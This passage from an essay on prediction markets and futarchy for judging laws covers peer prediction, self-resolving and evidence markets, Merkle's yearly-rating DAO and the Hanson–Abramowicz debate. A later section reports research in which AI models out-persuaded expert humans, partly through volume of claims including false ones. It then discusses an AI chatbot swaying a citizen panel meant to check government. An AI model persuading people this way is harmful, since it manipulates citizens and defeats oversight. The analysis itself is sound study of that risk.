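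A small chance of review makes research less profitable for traders. Suppose Hanson's market maker has b = 100 and a price of 0.5, and a trader expects a day's research to leave them with a probability estimate of either 0.8 or 0.2. If the judge always rules, the trader can expect to make $19.3. If the judge rules only one time in ten and trades are otherwise refunded, the expected profit falls to $1.93, so the trader probably won't do the research. To restore the original reward, the sponsor has to raise b to 1,000.

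| | Judge always rules, b = 100 | One in ten, b = 100 | One in ten, b = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | $91.6 | $91.6 | $916 |
| Trader's expected profit | $19.3 | $1.9 | $19.3 |
| Standard deviation of that profit | $55 | $18 | $185 |
| Sponsor's largest possible loss | $69.3 | $69.3 | $693 |
| That loss times the chance of a ruling | $69.3 | $6.9 | $69.3 |

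The sponsor's expected worst-case loss returns to its original level, but the actual loss now depends on the draw. In the worst case, the sponsor loses $693 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, with a standard deviation of $208. Across 100 laws with separate draws, the worst-case loss averages $6,931, with a standard deviation of about $2,080. The sponsor can remove this variation by drawing exactly ten of the 100 laws. If a ruling costs $50,000, reviewing ten laws instead of 100 saves $4.5 million in judging costs, while the subsidy for traders stays the same on average.

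Traders must put up ten times as much money, although they usually get it back. Someone with $200 to spare could move the price from 0.5 only to about 0.59, even if they were sure that 0.8 was right. The required b grows as reviews become rarer. If a judge can review only 100 of a million questions, b has to be a million, and moving a single price from 0.5 to 0.8 would take $916,000.

### A contest between models

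Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favours a scheme he calls distilled human judgement, which avoids this problem because nobody has to stake anything. Contestants submit AI models or simpler programs that answer every question, perhaps a million in all. A jury answers perhaps 100 of them, and the contestants don't know which. The organisers then find the mix of submissions that best fits the jury's answers and use that mix to answer the rest.

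The arithmetic works because a contestant can use one method for all the questions, so improving the method raises the score on whichever 100 count. This suits large sets of similar questions, but it gives hardly any reward for investigating one unusual question, and a major law may be unusual.

Deep Funding, a 2025 pilot of the scheme, set out to divide more than $170,000 committed by Buterin among about 4,300 open-source software projects. These were 34 projects that matter to Ethereum and the software they depend on. People would struggle to state what share of the credit a code library deserves, so 50 to 70 jurors instead judged which of two libraries mattered more to a third project, and by how much.

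Suppose a juror thinks B is k times as important as A, and a submission gives them weights of w_A and w_B. A squared-log rule scores the submission by adding up, over all the jurors' comparisons,

penalty = [ln(w_B / w_A) − ln(k)]²

Because the penalty is based on logarithms, a submission that doubles the juror's answer gets the same penalty as one that halves it. Suppose the juror rates library B four times as highly as library A. A submission that rates them equally gets a penalty of 1.92, and one that rates B eight times as highly gets 0.48. A mix that averages the logarithms, with a third of the weight on the first submission and two thirds on the second, gives 4 and has no penalty. Contestants shared a $30,000 prize pool in proportion to their weight in the final mix, so if this were the only comparison, these two would get $10,000 and $20,000.

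A perfect fit to one juror is worth little. Likewise, when there are many submissions and few comparisons, some mix will match the jurors' quirks by luck. The organisers can guard against this by testing the mix on comparisons that they didn't use to choose it. It is harder to catch a contestant who answers honestly about 4,299 projects and inflates the importance of the one he owns. A random sample measures average accuracy well, but if the jurors looked at 100 projects chosen at random, there would be only a 2.3 per cent chance that his was among them.

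### A trial with claims about the Industrial Revolution

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a small trial of sampled judgement with human forecasters. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking books by investigating a few of their claims. She chose ten claims from a history of industrialisation, *The Unbound Prometheus*, and spent three minutes on each to record a first impression. One claim was that Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe did. Forecasters then predicted how confident she would be in each claim after about 45 minutes of research. She researched eight of the ten, chosen at random, for a total of six hours.

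Nineteen of the forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting, and some had long track records. The average of their predictions had a logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly what someone would get for giving 70 per cent to something that happened. Van Nostrand's first impressions scored about −4, comparable to giving 5 per cent to something that happened. A second group, recruited from an online site for small paid tasks, also scored about −4.

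Much of the gap between −4 and −0.5 may have come from simply correcting overconfidence, which the logarithmic rule penalises heavily. The organisers suspect that the forecasters helped mostly by being less sure than Van Nostrand had been after three minutes. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. The comparison between the two groups is also unfair to the online workers, who put in less effort and didn't know whose opinion they were predicting.

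Some of the forecasters' success may have been self-fulfilling, since Van Nostrand read their comments while she worked. The organisers had removed all probabilities and opinions from the comments, leaving only sources and facts. She saw the predictions only after she had decided on her answers, and she changed none of them. But a forecaster who supplies evidence still has some influence over the verdict, as would anyone who lobbied an evaluator of laws.

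The trial didn't save money. Getting an answer from the nineteen forecasters cost an estimated 20 per cent more than asking Van Nostrand directly, not counting the time spent organising it. The trial also reviewed 80 per cent of the claims, so it can't show whether people would still make an effort with a one-in-ten chance of review, let alone one in 10,000. The organisers note that rewards would have to grow in proportion as more claims went unjudged. The trial can fairly be taken as evidence that informed people can predict a careful researcher's conclusions, which is the minimum that sampled judgement requires.

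### If the judge never rules

Even if a one-in-ten chance of a ruling is enough, removing the judge altogether can lose information. The simplest replacement is to reward people for agreeing with each other. Designers of an online game did this to label pictures cheaply, rewarding two strangers who typed the same word. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. The other player probably won't, so the first has reason to type just "lynx" and leave out the species.

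Peer prediction tries to fix this by rewarding a report according to how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose a housing law is equally likely to be good or bad, and each reviewer independently forms the right impression 80 per cent of the time. A reviewer with a good impression should think another reviewer has a 68 per cent chance of sharing it (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The organiser knows these figures, so it treats a report of "good" as a forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will report "good" with probability 0.68. It then pays the reviewer 100 + 100·ln(r), where r is the probability the forecast gave to what the colleague actually reports.

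If everyone else is honest, a reviewer with a good impression expects $37.3 for reporting it and $10.2 for claiming the opposite. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. Unfortunately, there is another equilibrium in which all the reviewers agree to report "good" about every law without reading any of them, and each earns $61.4.

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014), which Lehmann reviews, online workers played a simple version of the game and soon settled on dishonest reports that paid better. Workers on a flat wage were more truthful. Cheating was easy because the players could see what each combination of reports would pay and had many rounds to learn. Honesty also took no effort, since they only had to repeat a signal they had been shown. A flat wage might work less well if finding the truth took a day.

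Later designs make honesty the most profitable equilibrium, usually by asking each person many questions, but they are hard to explain to participants. Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms and finds the evidence for them limited and generally weak. Many of the experiments that seemed to support the well-known Bayesian truth serum told participants only that honesty would maximise their pay, and this often worked. In one experiment, people donating real money gave 44 per cent of their earnings. People asked what they would give said 77 per cent, but those who were also told that honesty paid best said 47 per cent. The assurance alone may explain such results. Professional traders would notice that it isn't strictly true, because honesty pays best only if everyone else is honest too.

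Two experiments are more encouraging, though neither completely separates pay from the truth. Karger and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people to make forecasts and paid some of them for matching the predictions of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy. This group did almost as well as people paid for matching real outcomes, and better than those on flat pay, but they probably assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth. In the other experiment, participants guessed which of two boxes was the "true" one and could do unpaid chores to gather clues. Those who bet on each other's guesses did more chores than people on flat pay, but fewer than people who bet on the right answer.

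### Letting the last trader settle the market

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the judge with the last trader. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and give a new probability. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few traders get a flat fee. Each of the others receives

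pay = b[r·ln(q / p) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))]

where p is the probability the trader found, q is the one the trader left, and r is the final one. This is Hanson's rule with the final report in place of the result. With b = 100, someone who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 gains $16.7 if the market closes at 0.8, and loses $8.7 if it drifts back to 0.5.

The argument for honest reporting is that the last trader has seen everyone's reports and so knows the most. An early trader might still exaggerate to make the last trader more certain, because two confident forecasts that agree pay more than two cautious ones that agree. But later traders add their own information, which gradually reduces the effect of the exaggeration. Traders near the end have too few others after them for this to work, so they are not scored against the final report.

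Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a trader's honest belief can differ from the final report that the trader expects. With k later traders to dilute the effect, the limit is

¼·[(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)]·(1 − δ)^k

Here η is the smallest probability of any private signal and δ measures how informative the signals are. If each trader's signal is right 80 per cent of the time, η and δ are both 0.2, and it takes 21 later traders to bring the limit below one percentage point. If the signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, it takes 149. Signals about a law's effects seem more likely to be of the weaker kind, and few legislative markets would attract 149 informed traders.

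Under these conditions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, but the conditions are demanding. Traders must all reason perfectly, care only about average profit, and start from the same view of the question. Their clues must also be independent once the truth is fixed. Traders who have all read the same newspaper article about a housing law don't meet that last condition. Srinivasan and colleagues regard tests with real participants as the most important next step.

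In simple peer prediction, participants can profit by all giving the same answer without effort. Their design prevents this, because traders who repeat the current price earn nothing. But a group that moves the price together can still profit. If b is 100 and the price goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and stays there, the scored traders collect $36.8 between them, whether they followed good evidence or a false rumour. A trader who knows the rumour is false will lose money by correcting it unless later traders can tell who is right.

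The main objection to doing without a judge is that the traders are guessing each other's guesses. Lehmann makes a similar complaint about an ordinary market that closes at a random time and pays its own closing price. He regards such a market as a bubble. He also mentions a market on whether psychology experiments would replicate. The organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. No participant objected, and the prices turned out to be right for 75 per cent of the experiments. However, the traders had believed throughout that real results would decide their bets, so the episode is not evidence that a market can work without real results.

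A very small chance of a real verdict would change the theory considerably. If the market pays only when a judge rules, the other traders' opinions no longer affect the payment, so a trader who knows that the rumour is false can expect to profit from correcting it. The remaining problem, a familiar one, is making b large enough for the correction to be worth the effort.

### Settling bets on the evidence submitted

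*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling bets with evidence, as a firmer basis than the last trader's opinion. Traders can submit this evidence as well as probabilities. The main example is a market for betting on which AI model is better at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that gets the question right. The market closes once it has collected a set number of questions.

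Submitting evidence earns money because b falls as good evidence accumulates. Suppose the price is 0.5 and a useful test question lowers b from 100 to 90. Someone who submits it and leaves the price alone gains 10·ln(2), or $6.93, whichever model wins. This could attract people who know something relevant but dislike gambling.

Traders might still hold back evidence that hurts their own bets. To discourage this, the market draws the winning model at random, with odds that favour the one with the higher score. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly they favour it. At a high temperature, no single trader's evidence can change the odds much, but the draw is close to a coin toss. Suppose one model answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly and the other 50 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the better model wins only 55 per cent of the time. At 0.1 it wins 88 per cent of the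 time, but the guarantee against withholding is ten times weaker. Hossain and colleagues reply that people can ignore the draw and read the collected evidence, which may well be more useful than the price.

Someone also has to reject test questions that are wrong, irrelevant or copied. Peer prediction doesn't work for this, because the reviewers may have bets of their own and would approve whatever helped them. Hossain and colleagues use a language model instead. Anyone who disagrees with its decision can bid for the right to challenge it, putting up money and a written argument, and the same model then decides again. If the model reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses it.

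A test question for an AI model usually has a checkable answer. Evidence about a housing law would instead include surveys, rent figures and interviews, and the language model would have to decide which of them counted in the law's favour. The market would then depend on the model's judgement, and the same model would rule on appeals against its own decisions. Hossain and colleagues accept that the model remains a central point of failure, but expect its errors to become rarer as models improve.

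## Betting on what the public will endorse

A government could also let the people who live under its laws judge them. "Public endorsement market" is a descriptive label for a market that pays according to later public approval. It covers several different bets, because the approval can come at different times, rest on different amounts of information, and apply either to a law or to the standard used to judge it.

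A hypothetical housing law has 60 per cent approval on the day it passes and 40 per cent five years later, after a lot of building work. A random panel then spends a week hearing evidence, including an estimate that rents would have risen faster without the law, and 65 per cent of its members approve. If a contract paid $1 times the share who approve, traders who foresaw these results would have priced it at 60, 40 or 65 cents, depending on which poll settled it. If laws needed a price above 50 cents to pass, whoever chose the poll would decide whether this one passed.

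A bet on a law's public approval on the day it passes pays out quickly, as bets on politicians' approval ratings already do. But people know little about the law then except what campaigners have told them, so the market adds hardly anything to an opinion poll.

After five years under a law, people know what has happened to their own rent, but they can't see what would have happened without the law, and they may blame it for a recession it didn't cause. If a law is rejected, nobody lives under it, so bets on the experience of living under it would be refunded.

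A panel that deliberates can hear evidence about the missing comparison. The price then forecasts what people would think if they knew more, which may be quite different from what most of them think now. The panel's conclusion also depends heavily on who presents the evidence.

The public could also vote on the value function, for example on whether to keep weights of 0.4 for income and 0.6 for health. One vote would cover hundreds of laws, but it would reveal little about public support for any one of them.

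### Merkle's yearly rating

Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of public key cryptography, proposed replacing the legislature with bets on how people rate their own lives. In his scheme, described in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), every citizen would rate the past year from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is an organisation whose rules run as a program on a blockchain.

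Merkle likes futarchy but thinks that electing people to define welfare keeps the weakest part of democracy. He argues that voters have little reason to study policies and that campaigns spend heavily to mislead them, whereas anyone can tell whether they have had a good year. In 2008, a commenter on Hanson's blog had already suggested asking everyone whether they were better off than before, with a penalty for deaths. Hanson replied that satisfaction surveys were a reasonable component of welfare.

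Traders would forecast a discounted average of all future ratings:

W(this year) = 0.05 × A + 0.95 × W(next year)

Here A is this year's average rating. This year counts for 5 per cent of the total, next year for 4.75 per cent, and the first 20 years together for 64 per cent. People who die stay in the average at a score they chose beforehand, and Merkle expects most people to choose a score close to 0.

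A bank would create the contracts by selling pairs of bonds for $1 a pair. One bond pays W dollars and the other pays 1 − W, so the bank always owes $1 on each pair and takes no risk. After each year's poll, holders can exchange part of a bond for cash. If the average rating is 0.7, the holder of a W bond receives 3.5 cents and a new bond for 95 cents times next year's W. This partly answers the complaint that bets on GDP+ would take decades to pay, since some money arrives every year. However, the bonds in Merkle's example pay no interest. If money earns 4 per cent a year elsewhere, the payments on a pair are worth less than 60 cents today, and nobody would give the bank a dollar for them. The bank would have to pass on interest, or pay in shares of an index fund as Hanson suggests.

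Anyone could propose a bill at any time. One conditional market would forecast W if the bill passed, and another would forecast W if it didn't. The bill would become law if the first forecast stayed higher than the second for a week.

Most bills would barely move these forecasts. A housing law that permanently raised the ratings of one citizen in a hundred by 0.1 would add 0.001 to W, or a tenth of a cent on a $1 bond. In *Michael Abramowicz, Guest-Blogging* (2008), a series of posts on a legal blog, Abramowicz warns that the difference between share price forecasts of $30.00 and $30.01 from two conditional markets could just be noise. He adds that traders have little incentive to study a decision with such a small effect. Merkle's rule sets no minimum gap, so a useless bill could pass by luck, and its author could resubmit it until it passed.

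Merkle describes an alternative for choosing a president that would give clearer signals. Citizens would rate each president a year after the term ends, and the candidate with the highest forecast rating would take office. In his example, three candidates have forecasts of 60, 50 and 40, and gaps that wide would stand out from the noise. With a four-year term, traders would have to predict public opinion five years ahead.

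Merkle also noticed that traders would ignore even a 20 per cent chance that a policy would kill everyone, because no one would be left to collect. For the most serious decisions, he therefore falls back on a judge. He suggests that a committee of experts vote on the danger shortly before the policy takes effect, and that traders bet on that vote when deciding whether to fund the policy.

### Rules that keep themselves in place

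Hanson, in *Merkle's Futarchy*, objects that citizens would do best to report only 0 or 1, and usually the same number every year, presumably because this gives them more influence. Suppose a housing law would reduce the quality of a tenant's year from 0.6 to 0.5. If she reports honestly, her rating falls by 0.1. If she reports 1 for any year better than 0.55 and 0 for anything worse, her rating falls by 1, which lowers the law's forecast ten times as much. This works only if her threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so she has to choose it carefully. Hanson thinks this big yes-or-no choice would be open to strong emotional distortions, and that voters would need a lot of practice with it.

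He is more worried about letting bets change the rules. Merkle would let the markets choose judges and amend almost any part of the system. They could even change the welfare measure if traders forecast that the change would raise welfare as originally measured. Hanson had barred bets from changing the basic voting rules, which an independent judiciary would enforce, because he feared that bad rules would otherwise keep themselves in place.

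Suppose a bill changes the survey question from "How was your year?" to "How was your year, considering the difficulties the country has faced?" The average rating rises from 0.6 to 0.7, though nobody is better off. Traders bet on what the survey will report, so they forecast a higher score and the bill passes. If someone then proposes to bring back the old question, traders correctly forecast that the score would fall to 0.6, and the proposal fails. Markets could also favour judges who would accept the new wording, since these judges would protect the higher score.

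Hanson's remedy is to keep calculating every old version of a measure to pay the bets made on it. If some people were still asked the old question, and their answers settled the bets on the bill, changing the wording for everyone else would gain nothing. Merkle may have meant something similar, because he calls the welfare measure "unmodifiable" in his summary, although he earlier allows markets to amend it. But the remedy doesn't cover publicity, since a government could raise the answers to both questions by surrounding the survey with cheerful advertising.

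Merkle saw much of this danger. He fears a government that stimulates the pleasure centres of its citizens' brains, so that they no longer care about anything and always report 1. He suggests making some survey rules permanent, or lowering the welfare score whenever a market forecasts that someone has corrupted the vote. The second remedy needs a trustworthy person to rule on whether corruption has occurred, but if the markets can be used to replace the judges, they can also be used to replace that person.

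*Futarchy Futurism*, a post on Hanson's blog, recommends futarchy mainly for organisations whose goals are simple, widely agreed on and hard to sabotage, such as raising a share price. A yearly rating is simple, but it would be much easier to sabotage than a share price.

### Predictocracy and the 2008 debate

In predictocracy, the system Abramowicz proposes, legislators would still vote on specific bills, but their votes would only settle bets. Traders in a "text-authoring market" would decide which amendments to accept and which bills to pass by forecasting how randomly chosen legislators would later judge them. In a reply quoted in *Predictocracy = Market Mechanisms for Public and Private Decision Making*, the writer, apparently Abramowicz, concedes that this market needs experiments and much more complicated software than existing markets do.

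He had earlier suggested a narrower version for government agencies. *Information Markets, Administrative Decision-making, and Predictive Cost-Benefit Analysis* proposes that traders forecast the result of a cost-benefit analysis done some years after a decision. The market would still depend on a later judgement, but the analyst would have to count costs and benefits instead of just approving or disapproving.

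In *Why Normative Markets?*, Abramowicz (2008) claims that a delayed verdict would also make lobbying harder. Bribing the evaluator after a law had passed would be too late to affect the law, so a lobby would have to convince traders beforehand that it was going to bribe an evaluator who had not yet been chosen.

Hanson and Abramowicz argued about the two systems on their blogs in February 2008. They agreed that either system could delegate particular decisions to the other, so the dispute was about which should make the most basic choices. In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, Hanson says that a society should use the most accurate method for its biggest decisions, even if it is slow and costly, so he doesn't mind if GDP+ can't settle small questions. Abramowicz replied that futarchy would also be too noisy to decide whether to delegate a small area of policy, unless the change would visibly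 affect GDP+.

Hanson and Abramowicz also disagree about how much people learn from experience. Hanson thinks that voters' illusions distort their view of past policies nearly as easily as their view of future ones, and that legislators pander to these illusions. If so, traders who forecast a legislator's verdict would be forecasting the illusions. Abramowicz expects his judge-like evaluators to do better, partly because they would have seen several years of results.

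Which of them is right seems to depend on how visible a law's effects are. Ten years after a tariff on steel, everyone can see the steelworks it saved, but hardly anyone notices the slightly higher price of every car and washing machine, so evaluators could easily repeat the original mistake. But a law that closes village post offices might barely lower GDP+ while leaving many old people lonely, and evaluators who talked to them would notice.

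Abramowicz's case for evaluators rests on harms like this, which no index measures. Hanson doesn't think judging each law separately is necessarily more accurate than using a formula. In his last post of the debate, he compares the choice to fitting a curve to data, where the curve should be simpler when the data is noisier. If people judge individual laws erratically, a few fixed weights may reflect their values better than their verdicts do. This argument is weaker against predictocracy than against a single judge, because traders already average over all possible evaluators. It still applies to mistakes that most evaluators would make about one law but not the next, such as overrating a harsh sentencing law because it was reviewed during a crime wave.

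Near the end of the exchange, Abramowicz reduced the dispute to one case. Suppose all you know about a policy is that one market forecasts that it will raise GDP+, and another forecasts that people will conclude some years later that it was a bad idea. Abramowicz would tentatively guess that GDP+ had left something out. He thought Hanson would guess that the later evaluators had missed something. Neither had evidence about which kind of mistake is more common, but a government that ran both markets could at least investigate the policies on which their forecasts conflicted.

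### A vote on the value function five years later

A commenter on Hanson's blog made what they called a "semiserious" proposal for "metafutarchy", or markets on whether future societies will think we chose the right welfare function. One could build a two-level system from this. The version here is an illustration, and neither Hanson nor Abramowicz proposed it.

At the lower level, a fixed value function ranks policies, and conditional markets forecast the score each policy would produce. At the upper level, a "retention market" forecasts whether people will want to keep that function. In five years, 500 randomly chosen citizens will hear evidence for a week and then vote, and each contract will pay $1 if a majority votes to keep the function.

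Suppose the function gives income a weight of 0.8 and health a weight of 0.2, and the lower markets keep choosing laws that raise incomes and damage health. Every forecast may be accurate, but traders in the retention market expect the panel to be angry about people's poor health, so the price falls from 0.70 to 0.45 and the government learns about the problem years before the vote.

The price alone could exaggerate the change in public support. If exactly half the population would vote to keep the function, random selection of the 500 panellists would typically shift the panel's result by about 2.2 percentage points. Traders who knew public opinion precisely would price the contract at 0.70 if support were 51.2 per cent and at 0.45 if it were 49.7 per cent, so the fall could reflect a loss of only 1.5 points. In practice, traders would be much less certain about opinion five years ahead,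 and a fall of this size would usually reflect a larger loss. A companion contract that paid according to the share of votes would help show how much support the function had lost.

At 0.45, traders still give the function nearly an even chance of survival, and the price doesn't show what people would prefer instead. So the fall should trigger a review rather than a repeal. A new random panel would compare the function with alternatives. Until it reported, the lower markets could pass only laws that scored well under both the existing weights and the main rival weights. A law that raised both income and health could go ahead, while one that raised income by damaging health would have to wait. Laws already in force would remain.

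The rule for triggering a review should be written in advance. If ministers could decide which price falls mattered, they would probably order a review only when they disliked the function. The rule might require a review whenever the average price over 30 days was below 0.50. A threshold for the price works better than one for the size of the fall, because a drop from 0.95 to 0.70 is as large as one from 0.70 to 0.45 but leaves the function likely to survive. The rule uses an average because prices can jump. If the market maker had a b of 1,000, one trader could push the price from 0.70 to 0.45 for $442.

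The rule must also keep the trigger from deciding the bets. If a price below 0.50 automatically scrapped the function and paid everyone who had bet against it, traders could win by pushing the price down, and others would sell because they expected this to happen. The function could be scrapped even if most people wanted to keep it. If the government scrapped the function and refunded the bets instead, nobody would find out whether the traders had been right. The scheduled vote therefore has to take place whatever the price does, and only that vote should settle the bets. If a review had already replaced the function, the panel would vote on whether the country should have kept it.

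Legislators who feared a review could still lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 the week the price reached 0.45. To prevent this, changes to the rule should take effect only after the next scheduled vote. A third market could forecast whether people would approve of the rule itself, but that market would need its own trigger. The system must ultimately rest on an ordinary constitutional decision, which is also why Hanson excluded his basic rules from the betting.

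### When a majority approves of harm

Suppose a law raises the yearly ratings of 90 per cent of citizens by 0.02 and lowers those of the other 10 per cent by 0.20. The average falls by 0.002, so the law would fail under Merkle's design. A market that paid according to the share of people who approved might well forecast 90 per cent approval. Merkle's design is better for the minority because it counts how badly people suffer. But if the minority's loss were 0.15, the average would rise by 0.003 and the law would pass.

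Merkle accepts that his system would allow the tyranny of the majority, but only when the majority gained more than the minority lost. He gives the possible example of jailing Typhoid Mary, a cook who spread typhoid without being ill herself. He also accepts that the system would confine anyone traders expected to cause more than one death.

The protection is weaker if citizens report only 0 or 1, as Hanson expects. A persecuted minority would already be reporting 0, so further harm to them wouldn't affect the average. People outside the system have no protection. Merkle points out that, as designed, his government would readily fight a war that killed only foreigners if citizens gained from it. He sees this as an argument for including everyone in the world.

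The retention market doesn't solve the problem. If the minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, about 50 of the 500 panel members will belong to it. They can try to persuade the other members but can't outvote them. A rule could require majority support within every affected group, but somebody would have to decide in advance which groups counted, and if many did, very little would pass.

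Abramowicz's more promising suggestion is to ask evaluators whether a law is consistent with a principle the community has already adopted, such as equal treatment. Judges who rule on a popular law today may twist the principle to save the law. An evaluator who rules years later has less reason to do so, because the ruling can't change what happened. This would help when people know a law is unfair but want it anyway, but not if most evaluators sincerely believed that the minority deserved the treatment.

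### When people get used to it

Ratings can recover even if conditions don't. Suppose a new factory permanently pollutes a town's air. The average rating falls by 0.2 in the first year, but as people get used to the smell and stop expecting to sit outside, the loss shrinks to 0.12, then to 0.06, and then stays at 0.02. Under Merkle's formula, the town's W falls by about 0.036, compared with 0.2 if nobody had adapted. Even if traders predicted the ratings perfectly, their estimate of W would leave out more than four fifths of the original loss.

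Whether that is a mistake depends on how one defines welfare. A man who has come to terms with losing a leg may be living almost as well as before, in which case his higher rating is correct. Someone who has stopped expecting clean air may have lost as much as on the first day, yet report the same rating as he does.

Merkle argues that even a starving five-year-old could take part in his system, because however the government obtained the child's rating, it would be unlikely to be 1. This is a fair point about acute hunger, but it is less reassuring for a child who has always been slightly short of food and has nothing to compare that with.

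Later approval of the value function may have the same fault. A panel whose members grew up with long working hours may vote to keep a function that ignores leisure because long hours seem normal to them. Adding life expectancy or hours worked to the function would catch some of these losses, since those figures don't improve when people lower their expectations, but someone would again have to choose the weights. The panel could also hear from people who live under different arrangements. That would give it a better basis for comparison, but would also make its vote depend more on who was most persuasive.

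### When persuasion wins the vote

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model arguing for it, and rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each change in agreement with the change among people who had chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

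| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's additional shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

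The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

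In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results matter for a panel that hears arguments and then votes. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to people. Suppose that 55 members of a panel of 100 wanted to drop a value function, and an advocate for keeping it spoke to each of them. At those rates, an AI would win over 26 of them and human advocates between 13 and 19, and either would reverse the result. However, a real panel would also hear from the other side, which nobody in these experiments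 did.

When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. These results are a reason to leave a long gap between the arguments and the vote, although people who wait ten months will also forget some of the accurate evidence. The experiments are also a weak test of an AI system that citizens might consult every day until the vote, because they tested a single conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effect. Their participants were also paid volunteers talking by text to strangers.

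Traders have no reason to correct for persuasion. If they expect an AI campaign to win over the panel, they will bid up the retention price before the campaign begins. A rise from 0.45 to 0.70 could then mean that the government's laws are working better or that traders expect its chatbot to persuade the panel. The vote is no longer an anchor if the chatbot is also the AI oracle whose advice the vote is supposed to check.

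The panel's organisers could give each side the same number of words and check every claim before the panel reads it. The experiment with the slower AI suggests that these measures would remove much of the advantage of having the better AI. They would do less to limit persuasion in general, since the coached debaters still moved opinion by 9.7 points in a single conversation at human speed.

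## Using market prices to pass or reject laws

Three different markets could be open on the same housing bill. One pays if the bill passes, another pays according to the score a fixed value function later gives the country, and the third pays if a judge or the public later approves of the law. Only the second and third bear on whether the bill is good. A price of 90 cents in the first means that traders expect the bill to pass, and they might expect the same of a very bad bill with a large majority behind it.

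A government that wants to act on those prices has to decide how big a price gap must be to count, how long it must last, and who can overrule the result. Hanson's futarchy has the most detailed rules for this, for markets that pay out based on a measured score.

### From proposal to law

Anyone could propose a law by paying a fee. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson gives the example of a $100,000 fee, with the proposer receiving $1 million if the law passes. A housing bill would have to state what people must do to comply, what happens if they don't, which existing laws it repeals and who will interpret it. Traders would average over the likely interpretations of a vague bill. Each bill would also name a short period during which it could pass.

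Two conditional markets then forecast GDP+, one if the bill passes and one if it fails. The bill becomes law if the first price is "clearly" higher. Hanson suggests, for example, a gap of at least twice the bid-ask spreads (the differences between the best offers to buy and to sell), averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. If the spread were one point on a 100-point scale, the gap would have to be at least two points in both weeks.

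Another market can veto the bill. Its traders bet on welfare as the legislature will define it in, say, a year, and the bill fails if prices clearly indicate harm. Suppose GDP+ ignores groundwater and the bill would drain a lot of it. The paired markets may favour the bill, but some traders might expect the legislature to correct the omission and bet that the bill will reduce welfare under the new definition. Hanson admits that this veto gives an advantage to representatives who privately know of coming changes to the definition.

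Courts could also strike down a bill that violated constitutional rights or substantially changed how the government measures welfare. Hanson would let them reject rigged definitions too, such as one that gives GDP+ a huge bonus if a particular road gets built. If courts failed to do this, he thinks the country would at worst return to something like ordinary democracy.

These rules can be very cautious at first because traders can later approve looser ones. If the basic rule required a price gap to last a year, traders could use it to pass a law that shortens this to a week. They could cut a $10 million proposal fee to $10,000 in the same way. Some fee is necessary because people will already have put effort into keeping up with new proposals whether or not a bill passes, so the paired prices don't reflect that effort.

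*Questions about Futarchy* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, asks which of two conflicting bills would become law if the markets favoured both. Under Hanson's rule, it seems to be whichever clears the threshold first. Suppose one bill would raise welfare by 2 points and a rival by 5. If traders think the rival has an 80 per cent chance of passing if the weaker bill fails, they should expect a gain of 4 points from that failure. This is more than the 2 points from passing the weaker bill, so it won't pass. If nobody has thought of the rival yet, the weaker bill passes and the rival must later beat it. That would do little harm if the bills set a tax rate, but a lot if they chose an airport site.

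### Companies, central banks and advice

Hanson would test this method on smaller decisions before a country relied on it. In one of his examples, a company's shares trade in two conditional markets, one that applies if the chief executive is dismissed by the end of the quarter and one that applies if they stay. The company's charter requires the board to dismiss the chief executive if the best bid in the dismissal market is above the lowest offer in the other for 90 per cent of the quarter's last week. Junior employees could trade anonymously, but the chief executive would have to trade under their own name.

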